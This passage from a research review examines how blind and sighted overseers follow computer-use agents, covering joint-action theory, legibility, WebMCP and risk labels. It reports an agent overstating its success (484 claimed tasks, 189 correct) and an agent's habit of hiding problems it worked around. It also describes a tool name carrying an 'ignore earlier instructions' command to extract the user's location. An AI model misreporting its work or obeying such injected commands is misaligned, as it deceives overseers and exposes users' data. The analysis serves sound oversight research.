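They also left out everything the partner with the crude picture said, although some of it was useful. One such partner, for example, volunteered that there were two rows of round or apple-shaped items at the top right. After observing similar behaviour between people, Chai and colleagues designed their robot to describe what it perceives.

Liu and Chai used the robot dialogues to test whether a program could learn the weights. All weights started at 1, and after each dialogue the program adjusted them to rank the correct pairing higher. After 20 dialogues, the weight for object type averaged 0.87 under low mismatch and 0.45 under high mismatch. Using the learned weights on other high-mismatch dialogues raised accuracy from 44.4% to 53.8%, and the whole gain came from the first five training dialogues. Accuracy didn't change under low mismatch, where there was little to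 correct.

The method could also learn that a single word was unreliable. When the researchers shifted every perceived object 300 pixels to the left, the weight for "left" fell to 0.19. A browser agent might similarly learn that button labels are reliable on a particular site but prices in the page structure are not.

This kind of learning depends on accurate feedback. Liu and Chai gave their program the correct pairing after every training dialogue and suggest that a real robot could get it by asking the person to confirm. But many people in the robot experiment believed the robot had learned names it had not learned. A robot that treated their satisfaction as proof of success could learn to rely on the wrong properties.

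### Overseers who use screen readers

Blind overseers routinely perceive an interface differently from the agent. A screen reader reads the page structure aloud one element at a time, while the agent may be choosing its clicks from a screenshot. Blind overseers also can't follow the agent's actions by watching the pointer move.

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows computers. The collection contains 40.4 hours of activity. Sighted participants mostly used the mouse and took 92 seconds per task on average. Blind and low-vision participants used only the keyboard, pressed about 179 keys per task and took 211 seconds. They completed about 85% of the tasks, compared with 99% for sighted participants. (As Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found with MAP,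 the two groups' methods differ much less.)

The two groups also differed in what they accepted as evidence that an action had worked. Sighted participants usually glanced at the screen and moved on. Blind and low-vision participants followed a routine that the researchers call "verify-before-commit". They waited for the screen reader to finish, often repeated the action to confirm its outcome, and listened for words such as "Saved" or "Added to cart". An agent that moves on as soon as the screen changes may get several steps ahead of an overseer who works this way.

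Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, completed fewer tasks when the researchers tried to solve this problem by having the agent work the way the overseer does. It completed 78.3% of the tasks with a mouse and keyboard, 41.7% with a keyboard alone, and 28.3% with a mouse and keyboard but a view magnified to 150%. The keyboard-only agent often sent commands to the wrong window after a dialog had opened. In all three conditions, the agent repeatedly carried out the intermediate steps but stopped without pressing "Save" or "Apply".

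Newer models would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that the agent could still see the full screen in the keyboard-only condition, which the paper calls the screen-reader condition. This tested an agent that works without a mouse, not one that receives the page as a blind person does. So it doesn't show whether sharing the overseer's representation would make an agent easier to follow.

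*Are We There Yet?* (2026) takes the opposite approach, changing what the overseer receives and leaving the agent as it is. It presents OLLA, a layer on top of existing agents that lets screen-reader users give commands, follow the agent's actions and review them afterwards. Eight blind people used OLLA on their own computers during a three-week diary study.

### Pausing for a choice

Even an overseer who followed every action would not learn about options the agent passed over. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four blind or low-vision people use a browser agent for a week on tasks they chose. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 of them correctly. Anyone who relied on its reports would have believed they shared much more common ground with it than they did.

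Of the 295 incorrect reports, 113 were about plain failures. The other 182 involved something the user had left open. In 107, the request lacked necessary information, such as a flight date. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one without asking. For example, when a participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent chose one of several flavours at the same price. According to interviews, participants were unaware of the alternatives in 95% of the cases where they had a choice. A sighted user might have noticed the other bottles while watching the page, but the study had no sighted group for comparison.

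Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, tries to notice these choices and stop. At each step, its language model writes questions about what the request leaves open and answers them from the page, the screenshot and the actions so far. It then does one of four things:

- It finishes any steps that must come first, such as sorting the products by price.
- It collects more details if it has found a choice but can't yet describe the options properly.
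- It pauses and asks the user if it has found a choice and can describe it.
- It carries on if the request leaves nothing important open.

When Morae pauses, it creates a small form with labelled options that a screen reader can read. It also plays different sounds for clicking, typing, needing an answer and completing an action.

Peng and colleagues compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae paused at the right step in 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator. But on tasks that needed no pause, Morae succeeded 44.8% of the time and Operator 55.5%. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment.

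The researchers also asked ten blind or low-vision people to use Morae, Operator and the simpler agent from the field study on shopping, calendar and document tasks. Participants made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 2.98 with Operator and 1.92 with the simpler agent. Tasks took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds each, than with Operator (87 seconds) or the simpler agent (56 seconds). All ten participants preferred Morae, although one would have been comfortable with fewer pauses and suggested letting users set their own level.

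Participants rated their awareness of the results at 6.4 out of 7 with Morae and 4.6 with Operator. These ratings measure perceived common ground, which was often misplaced in the robot experiment. The number of choices that matched people's preferences is better evidence that Morae improved true common ground. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the pauses, because Morae also had the forms and sounds.

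Operator ran in a remote browser and showed its work as a stream of images, which a sighted overseer could have watched live. Participants couldn't examine the page with their own screen readers, so they had to take Operator's results largely on trust.

### From tabletop objects to software

A computer-use agent could easily describe what it has found, as the robot does. It should also help to describe an element by its relation to others. On a menu with a dozen "Add to cart" buttons, "the one next to the Hawaiian pizza" identifies the right button for a sighted user. A blind user may need a relation that her screen reader also conveys, such as "the one under the heading 'Hawaiian'".

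Other features of the experiments are harder to reproduce in software. The director sees each block the Lego builder puts in place, but when an agent presses "Add to cart", the overseer may see only the press and not whether the item was added. A visible workspace can therefore lead the overseer to skip checks that are needed. Mistakes are also more serious, since a builder can remove a misplaced block but an agent may not be able to reverse a payment.

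The human was also right by design in the robot experiment. The robot had the faulty perception and succeeded by adopting the person's names for things. With software, the overseer may be the one missing information, for instance because her screen reader announces an unlabelled control only as "button". Sometimes neither party has the facts. If the screen shows £55 and the page structure shows £48, the amount the user is charged depends on the seller's server, so the overseer and the agent could reach true common ground about a price of £55 and both be wrong.

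The robot's software filled in sentence templates from the same internal record it used to identify the object, so a mistake in that record would show up in its descriptions. An agent's description may lack this advantage, because it would reveal a wrong click only if it came from the element the agent was about to press, not from the wording of the user's request.

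## Joint action, legible behaviour and the overseer's independence

In the robot experiment, a person and a machine worked on a task together. An overseer and a computer-use agent seem to do the same, since she makes the request and approves the payment while the agent does the clicking. But she also has to catch the agent's mistakes, and a close partner isn't always the best person to do that.

Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006), in *Joint action*, define joint action as any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their environment. Two people carrying a table fit this definition, as do a user and an agent buying a train ticket, if software counts as an individual. Theories of joint action differ on how much each partner must have in mind about the other.

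### How much partners have to share

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2008) describes an especially rich kind of sharing, a shared intention to act together. He imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at the same pace. All three avoid bumping into each other and can see what the others are doing, but only the friends are walking together, because only they share an intention to do so.

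In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a later lecture, Bratman builds shared intentions out of individual ones. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if:

- each intends that they travel to Boston together
- each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out locking the other in the boot of the car
- each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way
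- each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then, other things being equal
- all of this is largely out in the open between them

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, and allows that something else might also be. The travellers needn't think them through consciously, and they may have different reasons for going. The conditions are demanding when applied to software. An agent that bought the ticket after the user had called off her trip would still hold an intention that she had dropped. If it charged her personal card when she meant to claim the fare from her employer, their plans would not fit together.

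Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010), in *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action*, assume much less. In their example, a woman and another person lift a two-handled picnic basket into a car. She needs to represent the goal and her own task, which is to raise one handle, and to realise that her task alone won't achieve the goal. Vesper and colleagues write this as "ME + X", where X is another agent or some other force. In the simplest cases, she doesn't need to know what X's task is or think of X as having intentions.

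Chimpanzees may cooperate without representing each other's tasks. In one experiment, two chimpanzees succeeded in getting food that they could reach only by pulling both ends of a rope at about the same time. Vesper and colleagues point out that each animal could have succeeded by waiting until the rope went tight before pulling.

The lifting is supported by monitoring, which tracks how far a task or goal has got, and prediction, which anticipates how actions will unfold over the next moments. When prediction is hard, people also use "coordination smoothers", changes in behaviour or uses of objects that reliably make coordination easier. For example, pianists playing a duet raised their fingers higher when they could hear less of the music. Smoothers are most useful when someone knows little about the other's task, so an agent that always pauses at the checkout may help an overseer who can't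 follow the rest of its work.

Vesper and colleagues' minimal architecture is meant to explain how people carry out actions together from moment to moment. They accept that theories of language and intention are better suited to long-term plans, so the architecture doesn't compete directly with Bratman's theory. A computer-use task usually involves both planning and moment-to-moment coordination, since the user may agree a plan in the morning and have two seconds to stop a payment in the afternoon.

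Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich put more weight on shared representations. They argue that successful joint action depends on being able to share representations, predict the other's actions, and combine the predicted effects of both parties' actions. Knowing the other's task helps because it allows predictions well ahead of time. A pedestrian who knows what drivers do at a red light can predict, before any car slows down, that the cars will stop. Likewise, an overseer who knows that her agent must ask before paying can expect a prompt at the checkout and be at her desk for it.

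### Do people represent a partner's task?

Much of the evidence comes from a reaction-time test called the Simon task. A participant has a key on each side and presses the right key for a high tone and the left key for a low one. The tones come from the left or the right at random, and their location is irrelevant to the task. People still respond faster when a tone comes from the same side as the correct key. If they have only one key and respond to only one of the tones, this difference usually disappears.

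In *Representing others' actions*, Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz (2003) divided a task of this kind between two people sitting side by side, each with one key. The effect was about as large as in people who handled both keys alone, even though each person was doing the one-key version, which was not expected to produce it. When the same participants did their part without a neighbour, the effect was absent. The researchers concluded that people represent another person's actions in a way that is functionally equivalent to how they represent their own. Psychologists call this co-representation.

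Later work has weakened that conclusion. *The joint Simon effect* (Dolk, Hommel and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which a Japanese waving cat or a ticking metronome replaced the human neighbour, and the effect still appeared. Participants were presumably not representing a task for either object. People with brain damage who failed tests of reasoning about other minds also showed the effect.

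Dolk and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call referential coding. Someone alone with a single key has no reason to think of her key press as "left". When another noticeable event happens beside her, she has to tell the two apart, and location is the easiest way. She then thinks of her own response as "left", so a signal from the left speeds it up. A metronome beside her can produce the same effect as another person's key press.

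Social factors still matter. The effect shrank or vanished when people competed or when their partner was intimidating. In one study, participants worked with a program, but only those who believed their unseen partner was a person rather than a computer showed the effect. Dolk and colleagues note that another study contradicts this result. They explain most of the social findings by similarity, arguing that the more alike two actions seem, the more people need location to tell them apart.

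So the 2003 experiment doesn't establish that partners automatically take on each other's tasks. Even on its original interpretation, it concerned one key press in response to one signal. An overseer who has never learned how her agent searches for tickets won't represent a 40-step search just by working alongside the agent.

### What partners owe each other

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) use examples from relay races, road traffic and aviation to examine what partners have to do for each other. Joint activity begins with the Basic Compact, their term for a usually unspoken commitment to support the coordination. It includes setting aside some of one's own short-term goals, repairing lost common ground and warning the others before dropping out. If Bob is following Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way,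 she has to drive more slowly than usual and tell him before she turns off.

The Compact supports three requirements. Partners must be able to predict each other with reasonable accuracy, which Klein and colleagues call interpredictability. They must maintain their common ground, which weakens as each learns things the other doesn't. They must also be directable, so that one can alter what the other is doing when conditions change.

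An aircraft's flight automation failed these requirements in a simulator study they describe. Pilots had programmed an approach to one runway, with altitude limits along the way, when air traffic control moved them to the parallel runway. The limits still applied. But when the pilots entered the new runway, the automation deleted the limits, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Twelve of the other 14 noticed too late to stay within the limits.

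A shopping agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a user asks for a Friday ticket for under £50, and later changes the day to Saturday. If the agent starts a new search without the price limit, it has followed the new instruction but become less predictable.

Klein and colleagues also identify a pattern they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, in which one party wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know there is anything to ask about, and their silence seems to confirm that they knew. In another simulator study, a captain who suspected a fuel leak asked the first officer, who was flying the plane, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer said no. The plane was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others knew about the leak. The crew took ten more minutes to establish that they were losing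 fuel. An agent that has worked around an expired payment card might likewise say no when its overseer asks whether there were any problems.

According to Klein and colleagues, software can't enter fully into a Basic Compact, and at best might one day take part as a young child does. Their example was a navigation service that could find the shortest route but not the least confusing one, because it didn't know which landmarks the traveller would recognise. That example no longer applies to language models, since they can ask the traveller. The asymmetry between person and software remains when an agent fails to notice that its user is confused or has stopped reading.

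One remedy they discuss is a policy, meaning a limit enforced from outside the agent that people can change while the agent runs. If a harness blocks any payment above £50, the overseer can predict that the agent won't make a larger one, even when she can't predict its next click.

### Predictable and legible actions

An action is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer the goal early from the action. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa drew this distinction in 2013 for robots reaching towards objects.

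In their model, an observer expects a robot to act efficiently, so its route *ξ* has a cost *C(ξ)*, such as its length. Predictability falls as the cost rises:

predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C(ξ)*)

For legibility, the observer starts from the steps so far and works out how probable each possible goal *g* is:

P(*g* | steps so far) ∝ P(steps so far | *g*) × P(*g*)

P(steps so far | *g*) = exp(−*C*(steps so far) − *C*(best way on to *g*)) ÷ exp(−*C*(best route from the start to *g*))

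If the robot has kept to the best route to *g*, the last expression equals 1. Each unit of detour multiplies it by about 0.37, so a route that would be a long way round to the cup is evidence that the robot isn't heading for the cup. The legibility of a whole route is then an average of the observer's belief in the true goal, with more weight on the early steps:

legibility(*ξ*) = sum of [P(true goal | steps up to *t*) × *f(t)*] ÷ sum of *f(t)*

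Here *f(t)* is larger for earlier steps. (For continuous motion, the sums are integrals.)

Suppose an agent is buying a single bag of coffee from a site that also sells monthly deliveries. The overseer at first thinks the agent is equally likely to be buying either one. The agent can choose "one-off order" on the product page or earlier, in a menu at the top of the site. The example gives the probabilities directly to keep the arithmetic short.

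Whatever they want, 90% of shoppers search for a product first. Of those who want a single bag, 10% begin by choosing "one-off order" in the menu. Of those who want monthly deliveries, 1% do so by mistake. An overseer who sees the agent make that choice first should therefore update to:

P(single bag | "one-off" first) = (0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.91

On the product page, 90% of shoppers who want a single bag choose "one-off order", compared with 9% of those who want monthly deliveries. That choice has the same effect on her belief, but it comes later. Every other step is equally likely under both goals.

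| Step | Usual route | Belief in "single bag" | Early-choice route | Belief in "single bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for coffee | 50% | Choose "one-off order" | 91% |
| 2 | Open the product | 50% | Search for coffee | 91% |
| 3 | Choose "one-off order" | 91% | Open the product | 91% |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three steps, the usual route has a legibility of (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.91) ÷ 6 = 0.57, and the early-choice route has a legibility of 0.91. The early-choice route is more legible but less predictable. An overseer who already knew the goal would have given it a probability of only 10%, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% for the usual route.

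Whether an overseer needs predictable or legible behaviour depends on what she is unsure of. If she knows what the agent is trying to do and wants to notice when it goes wrong, predictable behaviour helps because anything odd stands out. If she isn't sure how the agent has interpreted "get me some coffee", she needs legible behaviour, which reveals the agent's interpretation while she can still correct it.

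Now suppose she reads a log that records each page the agent opens but no menu choices. On both routes she sees a page of search results and then a product page, which are equally likely under either goal. Because the log omits the agent's unusual first step, her belief stays at 50% throughout, and both routes have a legibility of 0.50. A colleague who opens the live view at step 2 can still see the earlier choice if the menu displays "one-off order".

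In the formula, this means replacing the steps so far with whatever part of them a given observer receives. How legible a route is depends on the observer, so a developer who tests an agent's behaviour on people watching the whole screen can't assume it will be equally clear to someone reading a log or using a screen reader.

Making a robot's movements more distinctive helps people infer its goal, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a program exaggerate a robot's movements and limited how far they could stray from what people expected. Viewers could infer the goal better when the movements stayed within that limit, but movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. An agent that opened three irrelevant menus to signal its purpose would probably confuse its overseer in the same way.

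### Legible behaviour in teams

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether a legible leader makes a team faster. Each team consisted of two simulated agents on a grid. The leader knew the order in which the team had to complete its goals, and the follower had to infer each goal from the leader's actions using Bayes' rule. In one condition the leader took the most efficient actions. In the other it took legible actions, which distinguished its goal from the alternatives, such as by staying well away from other items on its way to the right one.

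In the foraging task, both agents had to reach each of six food items. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than the other teams on five of the sizes, and in about the same number on the other two. The follower of a legible leader identified the next item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner on grids of 10 by 10 and larger, and half a step to one step sooner on the smaller grids. Faria and colleagues describe this gain as significant on every grid, but they report a p-value of 0.08 for the smallest.

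The other task was to catch seven prey that ran away. On the smallest grid, legible leaders cut the average time from about 113 steps to 90. They made no difference to the time on the two larger grids, although the follower still recognised the target sooner on the middle one. Faria and colleagues suggest that while the leader signals its intentions, the prey have time to group together.

These results support legible behaviour when nothing else changes while the agent makes its goal clear, which is more true of filling a shopping cart than of bidding in an auction. They are weaker evidence about human overseers, because the follower had the right model of the leader's possible goals, saw all its moves and never got distracted. The follower also had to act on what it inferred, whereas an overseer may only have to judge the agent's behaviour.

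### Is the overseer a partner?

The argument for treating the overseer as a partner in joint action is that she can't redirect an agent she can't predict. To stop a wrong payment, she needs to know that a payment is coming, what it is for and how long she has to stop it. Klein and colleagues would add that the agent also has to know something about her, such as whether she has seen a price change. On this view, oversight improves as the overseer and the agent share more.

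Others doubt that the relationship is a partnership. Klein and colleagues report that William Clancey, a researcher on human-machine work, would rather call such software an "assistant", because true collaboration requires having projects of one's own. Bratman's 2008 account covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else, such as two people singing a duet. It excludes an orchestra with a conductor, and an overseer who can veto every action is closer to the conductor. These objections concern what to call the relationship. The overseer still has to coordinate with the agent, as a conductor does with the players.

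A more practical objection is that similarity between overseer and agent can make the overseer's checks worse. Vesper and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional pianists played duets with recordings. The pianists kept better time with recordings of themselves than with recordings of others, presumably because they could predict their own playing best. A copy of oneself would therefore be an ideal partner for coordination, but it would be close to useless for checking because it would make the same mistakes.

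Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its purchases wrong, and the overseer misses 20% of those errors for reasons of her own, such as tiredness. If her misses have nothing to do with the causes of the agent's errors, 2% of purchases go wrong without anyone noticing. But some of the agent's errors may have a cause that misleads her as well. For instance, the agent may take an old price from the page structure and write it in the log, which is all she reads. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that are certain to mislead her too, and *m* the proportion of the remaining errors that she misses. Then:

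undetected errors = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

The last column adds a second overseer who is just as careful, works separately and reads the same log.

| Share of errors that mislead the overseer too | Undetected, one overseer | Undetected, two overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A second overseer removes four-fifths of the errors that got past the first when no errors are shared, but less than a seventh when half of all errors are shared. More careful reading also helps little when half are shared. An overseer who halved her miss rate to 10% would reduce undetected errors only from 6% to 5.5%. Better evidence that cut the shared portion to 10% of all errors would reduce undetected errors to 2.8%, even if her miss rate stayed at 20%.

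However, an independent check is of little use if the overseer can't understand what she is checking. Suppose she gets her evidence from an entirely separate source, but the agent describes its work in terms she barely follows, so she misses 60% of its errors. The rate of undetected errors is again 6%, the same as for the overseer who understands everything but shares half the agent's errors.

### A common vocabulary with separate evidence

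The two sides of this dispute mostly disagree about sharing because they have different things in mind. To coordinate, the agent and the overseer must mean the same by their words and know roughly what the other will do next, but they don't need the same evidence. Klein and colleagues, who set demanding requirements for partners, also say that partners needn't know or think the same things. They list cross-checking from different perspectives among the reasons for working together, and suggest that reconciling those perspectives can improve performance.

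The minimal architecture supports the same conclusion. The woman lifting the picnic basket can do her part by monitoring her own handle and whether the basket is rising, without following what her partner does. An overseer could similarly watch the cart without following the agent's clicks. The overseer would then have no advance warning of the agent's next move, but a coordination smoother, such as a fixed pause before every payment, could provide it.

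A common vocabulary makes separate evidence more useful because it helps the overseer recognise a disagreement. For the train ticket, it would define "total price" to include any booking fee. The agent would report the total it found, and the overseer would get hers from another source, such as the rendered checkout page. If the agent reports £48 and she sees £55, she knows something is wrong. Without the agreed term, she might assume the agent had left out a £7 fee and approve the purchase.

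The vocabulary can also be a source of shared errors. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' MAP labels, for example, do not include price. An agent and an overseer who described purchases only in those terms could agree about a ticket purchase even if the ticket cost twice what the overseer wanted to pay. Some overlap in their errors will therefore remain however separate their evidence is, and the overseer needs to be able to raise things that the agreed terms leave out.

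Evidence can also seem more independent of the agent than it is. A screenshot in the trace doesn't depend on the agent's wording, but if the agent chose which screenshot to include, it may have left out the one that showed the problem. A second AI model that reviews the purchase from the same page structure can repeat the same outdated price. The live view avoids both difficulties, but a seller's page that displays the wrong total will mislead both the overseer and the agent.

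The order in which the overseer checks the log and the cart may also matter. Someone who has just read "Added three items" in the log may see three items in the cart even if it holds a different number. She could look at the cart first, write down what it contains and then open the log. This would take a few seconds and might have helped the TangleTown participant. This is a conjecture, since none of the experiments on co-representation involved checking another person's work.

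Separate evidence has drawbacks. If the overseer's own source is wrong for 5% of the purchases that the agent got right, she will stop another 4.5% of all purchases needlessly. Separate evidence also often arrives too late, as a receipt does. A bank can supply it in time by asking her to confirm the amount and the seller's name in the bank's own app before any money moves. Those details come from the payment request, not the agent's account of it, but they don't show whether the ticket is for the right day.

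## Proposals for shared descriptions of actions

An agreed term such as "total price" helps an overseer only if something attaches it to the right amount each time the agent acts. The agent could do this, because it has the request. The shop's software could do it, because the shop's developers know what each button is for. A separate component could monitor the screen and record what changed. Researchers and companies have tried all three approaches, which differ mainly in what the overseer has to trust.

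Five tests apply to each proposal:

- Does the description refer to the same thing for both parties, so that the agent and the overseer would accept the same ways of carrying out the action?
- Is it faithful, meaning that it matches what the agent did and why?
- Is it at a useful level? "Click (1032, 618)" leaves out the pizza, and "get dinner" leaves out the price.
- Does it work for most software?
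- Can the overseer check it against evidence that doesn't come from whoever wrote it?

### Descriptions written by the agent

An agent can describe its work in any program it can operate, without help from the program's developers. Magentic-UI's plans and logs are examples. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the user correct the agent through the plan.

Plover works from screenshots. A planner model turns the request into steps, which the user can edit and approve, and a separate executor carries them out with the mouse and keyboard. A feed condenses the clicks and keystrokes into short sentences about what the agent is trying to do, and a drawer holds the detailed logs. To correct the agent, the user can edit a step, write an instruction or draw on the latest screenshot. All six people in an early study found drawing more precise than words for showing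 the agent where to click, though several were unsure how their marks would affect the plan.

The plan at time *t* is *Pₜ* = (*Cₜ*, *Uₜ*), where *C* contains the completed steps and *U* the pending ones. A revision may change the pending steps but not the completed ones, so *Cₜ₊₁* = *Cₜ*. Suppose the user asks for a large pizza after the agent has added a medium. The planner must add steps that replace the medium, and can't present a new plan that omits the step that added it.

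The same rule preserves false entries. If the executor marks "Add the Hawaiian pizza" as completed when the kitchen has run out of pineapple, later revisions will keep that entry. Plover treats the agent as stuck only when the agent repeats its actions and successive screenshots barely change, so it would not flag an agent that pressed "Add to cart" once and moved on.

To test the system, Venkatesan and colleagues took 38 browser and desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed and reran them without human help. Twelve succeeded. On the other 26, the paper's first author stepped in about twice per task, and 17 then succeeded completely and 6 partially. The researchers describe this as an upper bound, since ordinary users would not know the system as well as its designer does. This upper bound is hard to interpret without another unaided run of the 26 tasks, because some of the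 17 might have succeeded without help, as the first twelve did.

An overseer can compare Plover's plan with the live view beside it while she is watching. If she comes back an hour later, she depends largely on the agent's own account of what it did.

### Labels that software already has

Developers already label many of their controls for screen readers. A button's accessibility entry gives its role and name, and may also include whether it is enabled and which actions it supports.

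*Tactile* lets an agent control a desktop program through these accessibility entries where good ones exist, through text recognised in the screenshot where none do, and through purely visual control as a last resort. If a button has its own press action, *Tactile* triggers that action instead of clicking on a point. On a set of macOS tasks, adding *Tactile* raised the success rate of Codex, an OpenAI agent, from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about ten percentage points on tasks where the programs had useful accessibility information and under six on the others. These success rates don't measure whether anyone could follow the agent's work.

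Accessibility labels do well on the test of shared reference for a blind overseer, because her screen reader announces the same role and name that the agent reads. A sighted overseer sees the visible label, which may differ. Accessibility labels are widely available, but many controls have none. They are also too low-level for most decisions. For example, "Button, Add to cart, enabled" omits the dish, the size and the price.

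If developers add more detail for agents, screen-reader users might have to listen to it. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG) reviews new proposals for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. In a discussion recorded in the group's *Incubation* thread, members considered whether the accessibility tree could carry descriptions for agents. One concern was that developers had already begun putting text for agents into ARIA attributes, the parts of a page's code that supply roles and names to assistive technology.

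### Actions that a site declares

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that agents should have their own interfaces, since screens suit people and programming interfaces suit developers. Their proposed "Agentic Web Interface" would offer actions chosen for agents. A site might allow an agent more actions than its programming interface does, but fewer than it allows a person.

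Lù and colleagues set out six principles: the interface should follow a standard, serve human users, be safe, give agents efficient representations, cost little to host and be easy for developers to maintain. Serving human users includes letting a person pause the agent and change the task, but none of the six principles requires that the person be able to read what the agent reads. The paper deliberately offers no prototype, but it suggests that sites share a set of high-level actions with the same outcome everywhere, so that "add to cart" would mean the same thing at a restaurant and a bookshop.

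According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, high-level actions are often easier to log than clicks, but each one carries more authority, so a single mistake can do more damage.

The closest thing in use today is WebMCP, which lets a web page declare actions that an agent can call. It adapts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data that Anthropic published in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that an MCP tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts. According to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* (2026), an agent using WebMCP no longer has to work out what a button is for, because the website declares the button's purpose.

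*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, gives each tool a description and an optional title. The title is a label for people that the browser can show in its interface. If there is no title, the browser can display something else. The description helps the agent decide when and how to use the tool. A site could therefore show the overseer "Start free trial" while the agent reads "Start a trial that renews at $10 a month", and each text would still serve its specified purpose.

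The draft also does not give names the fixed meaning across sites that Lù and colleagues wanted. One restaurant's `addToCart` might only add a dish, while another's might also open the checkout.

WebMCP is still an experimental draft, neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. In May 2026 the community group behind it planned an early review by W3C's accessibility, privacy and security groups (W3C, *14 webmachinelearning minutes*, 2026). Chrome began an "origin trial" with version 149, in which sites register to use WebMCP with their real visitors. In September, *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reported that the trial would run through version 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported WebMCP. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among the companies putting it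 into live products. In early December, *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (Microsoft, 2026) described a similar trial in Edge, starting with version 159.

If a site declares no tools, an agent needs another way to work on it. Microsoft notes that an agent can still use the ordinary buttons on a site that does declare tools. An overseer who reads only a list of tool calls could miss a purchase that the agent made by clicking.

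### Hints about risk

A description can also include a risk label. MCP's specification has had "annotations" for this purpose since March 2025. A developer can mark a tool as read-only or as destructive, meaning it may delete or overwrite something rather than only add to what is there. If the developer omits both labels, the tool counts by default as one that can make changes, possibly destructive ones.

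These labels don't match an overseer's concerns. An honest developer could mark a payment tool as non-destructive, because a payment adds an order and deletes nothing. WebMCP's labels fit better. According to a security guide from Chrome for Developers (2026), sites should set `consequentialHint` on tools for significant or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can request confirmation. Sites should also set `readOnlyHint` on tools that change nothing and `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return text from outsiders, such as customer reviews.

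A label has an effect only if the agent's software acts on it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes an application that passes the model's requests straight to the tools. The application logs each call but gives no one a chance to approve or refuse it.

### Why a site's own label may be wrong

The site writes both the description and the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, and nothing in WebMCP compares them. In a comment on a W3C security discussion, Jones quotes a warning: "There is no guarantee that the WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." Jones fears that an agent could end up ordering goods on a user's credit card, and wants a separate layer that checks whether the results match the stated intent.

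Some sites will deliberately give their tools false labels, and they may also use the labels to attack the agent. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, gives the example of a weather tool whose name contains a command to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the user's location. A language model receives the name along with the user's request and may follow the command, while an overseer who sees only the tool's title notices nothing wrong.

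Honest businesses also have reasons to label actions inaccurately. If a shop marks its checkout as consequential, the browser may interrupt the sale, so the shop may sell more by leaving the mark off. Other labels will be wrong because a developer changed what a tool does and forgot to update its description.

Google's advice relies partly on information from the sites it warns about. In a companion guide for agent developers, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends assuming that every tool changes something unless its description or its `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. This default is sensible for a site that forgot the label, but a dishonest site can get around it by setting `readOnlyHint` to true.

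MCP's specification is stricter and requires the agent's software to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted source. This rule works for a company that connects its agent to ten tools it has vetted, but it helps less when an agent visits a restaurant's site for the first time.

### A precedent from cryptocurrency wallets

Owners of cryptocurrency also have to approve things they can't read. To authorise a transaction on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, a person signs data with a secret key, and nobody can easily reverse the result. Many wallets displayed that data as a long string of digits and letters, so people signed without knowing what they were agreeing to, a practice known as blind signing. In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after altering a web page that its staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine transfer,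 but the data the staff signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

"Clear signing" means showing people readable text about what they are about to sign. EIP-712, a standard from 2017, lets a wallet display named fields such as "recipient" and "amount", and ties those fields to the signature. Let H be a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and let ‖ mean joining pieces of data together. The wallet signs this fingerprint:

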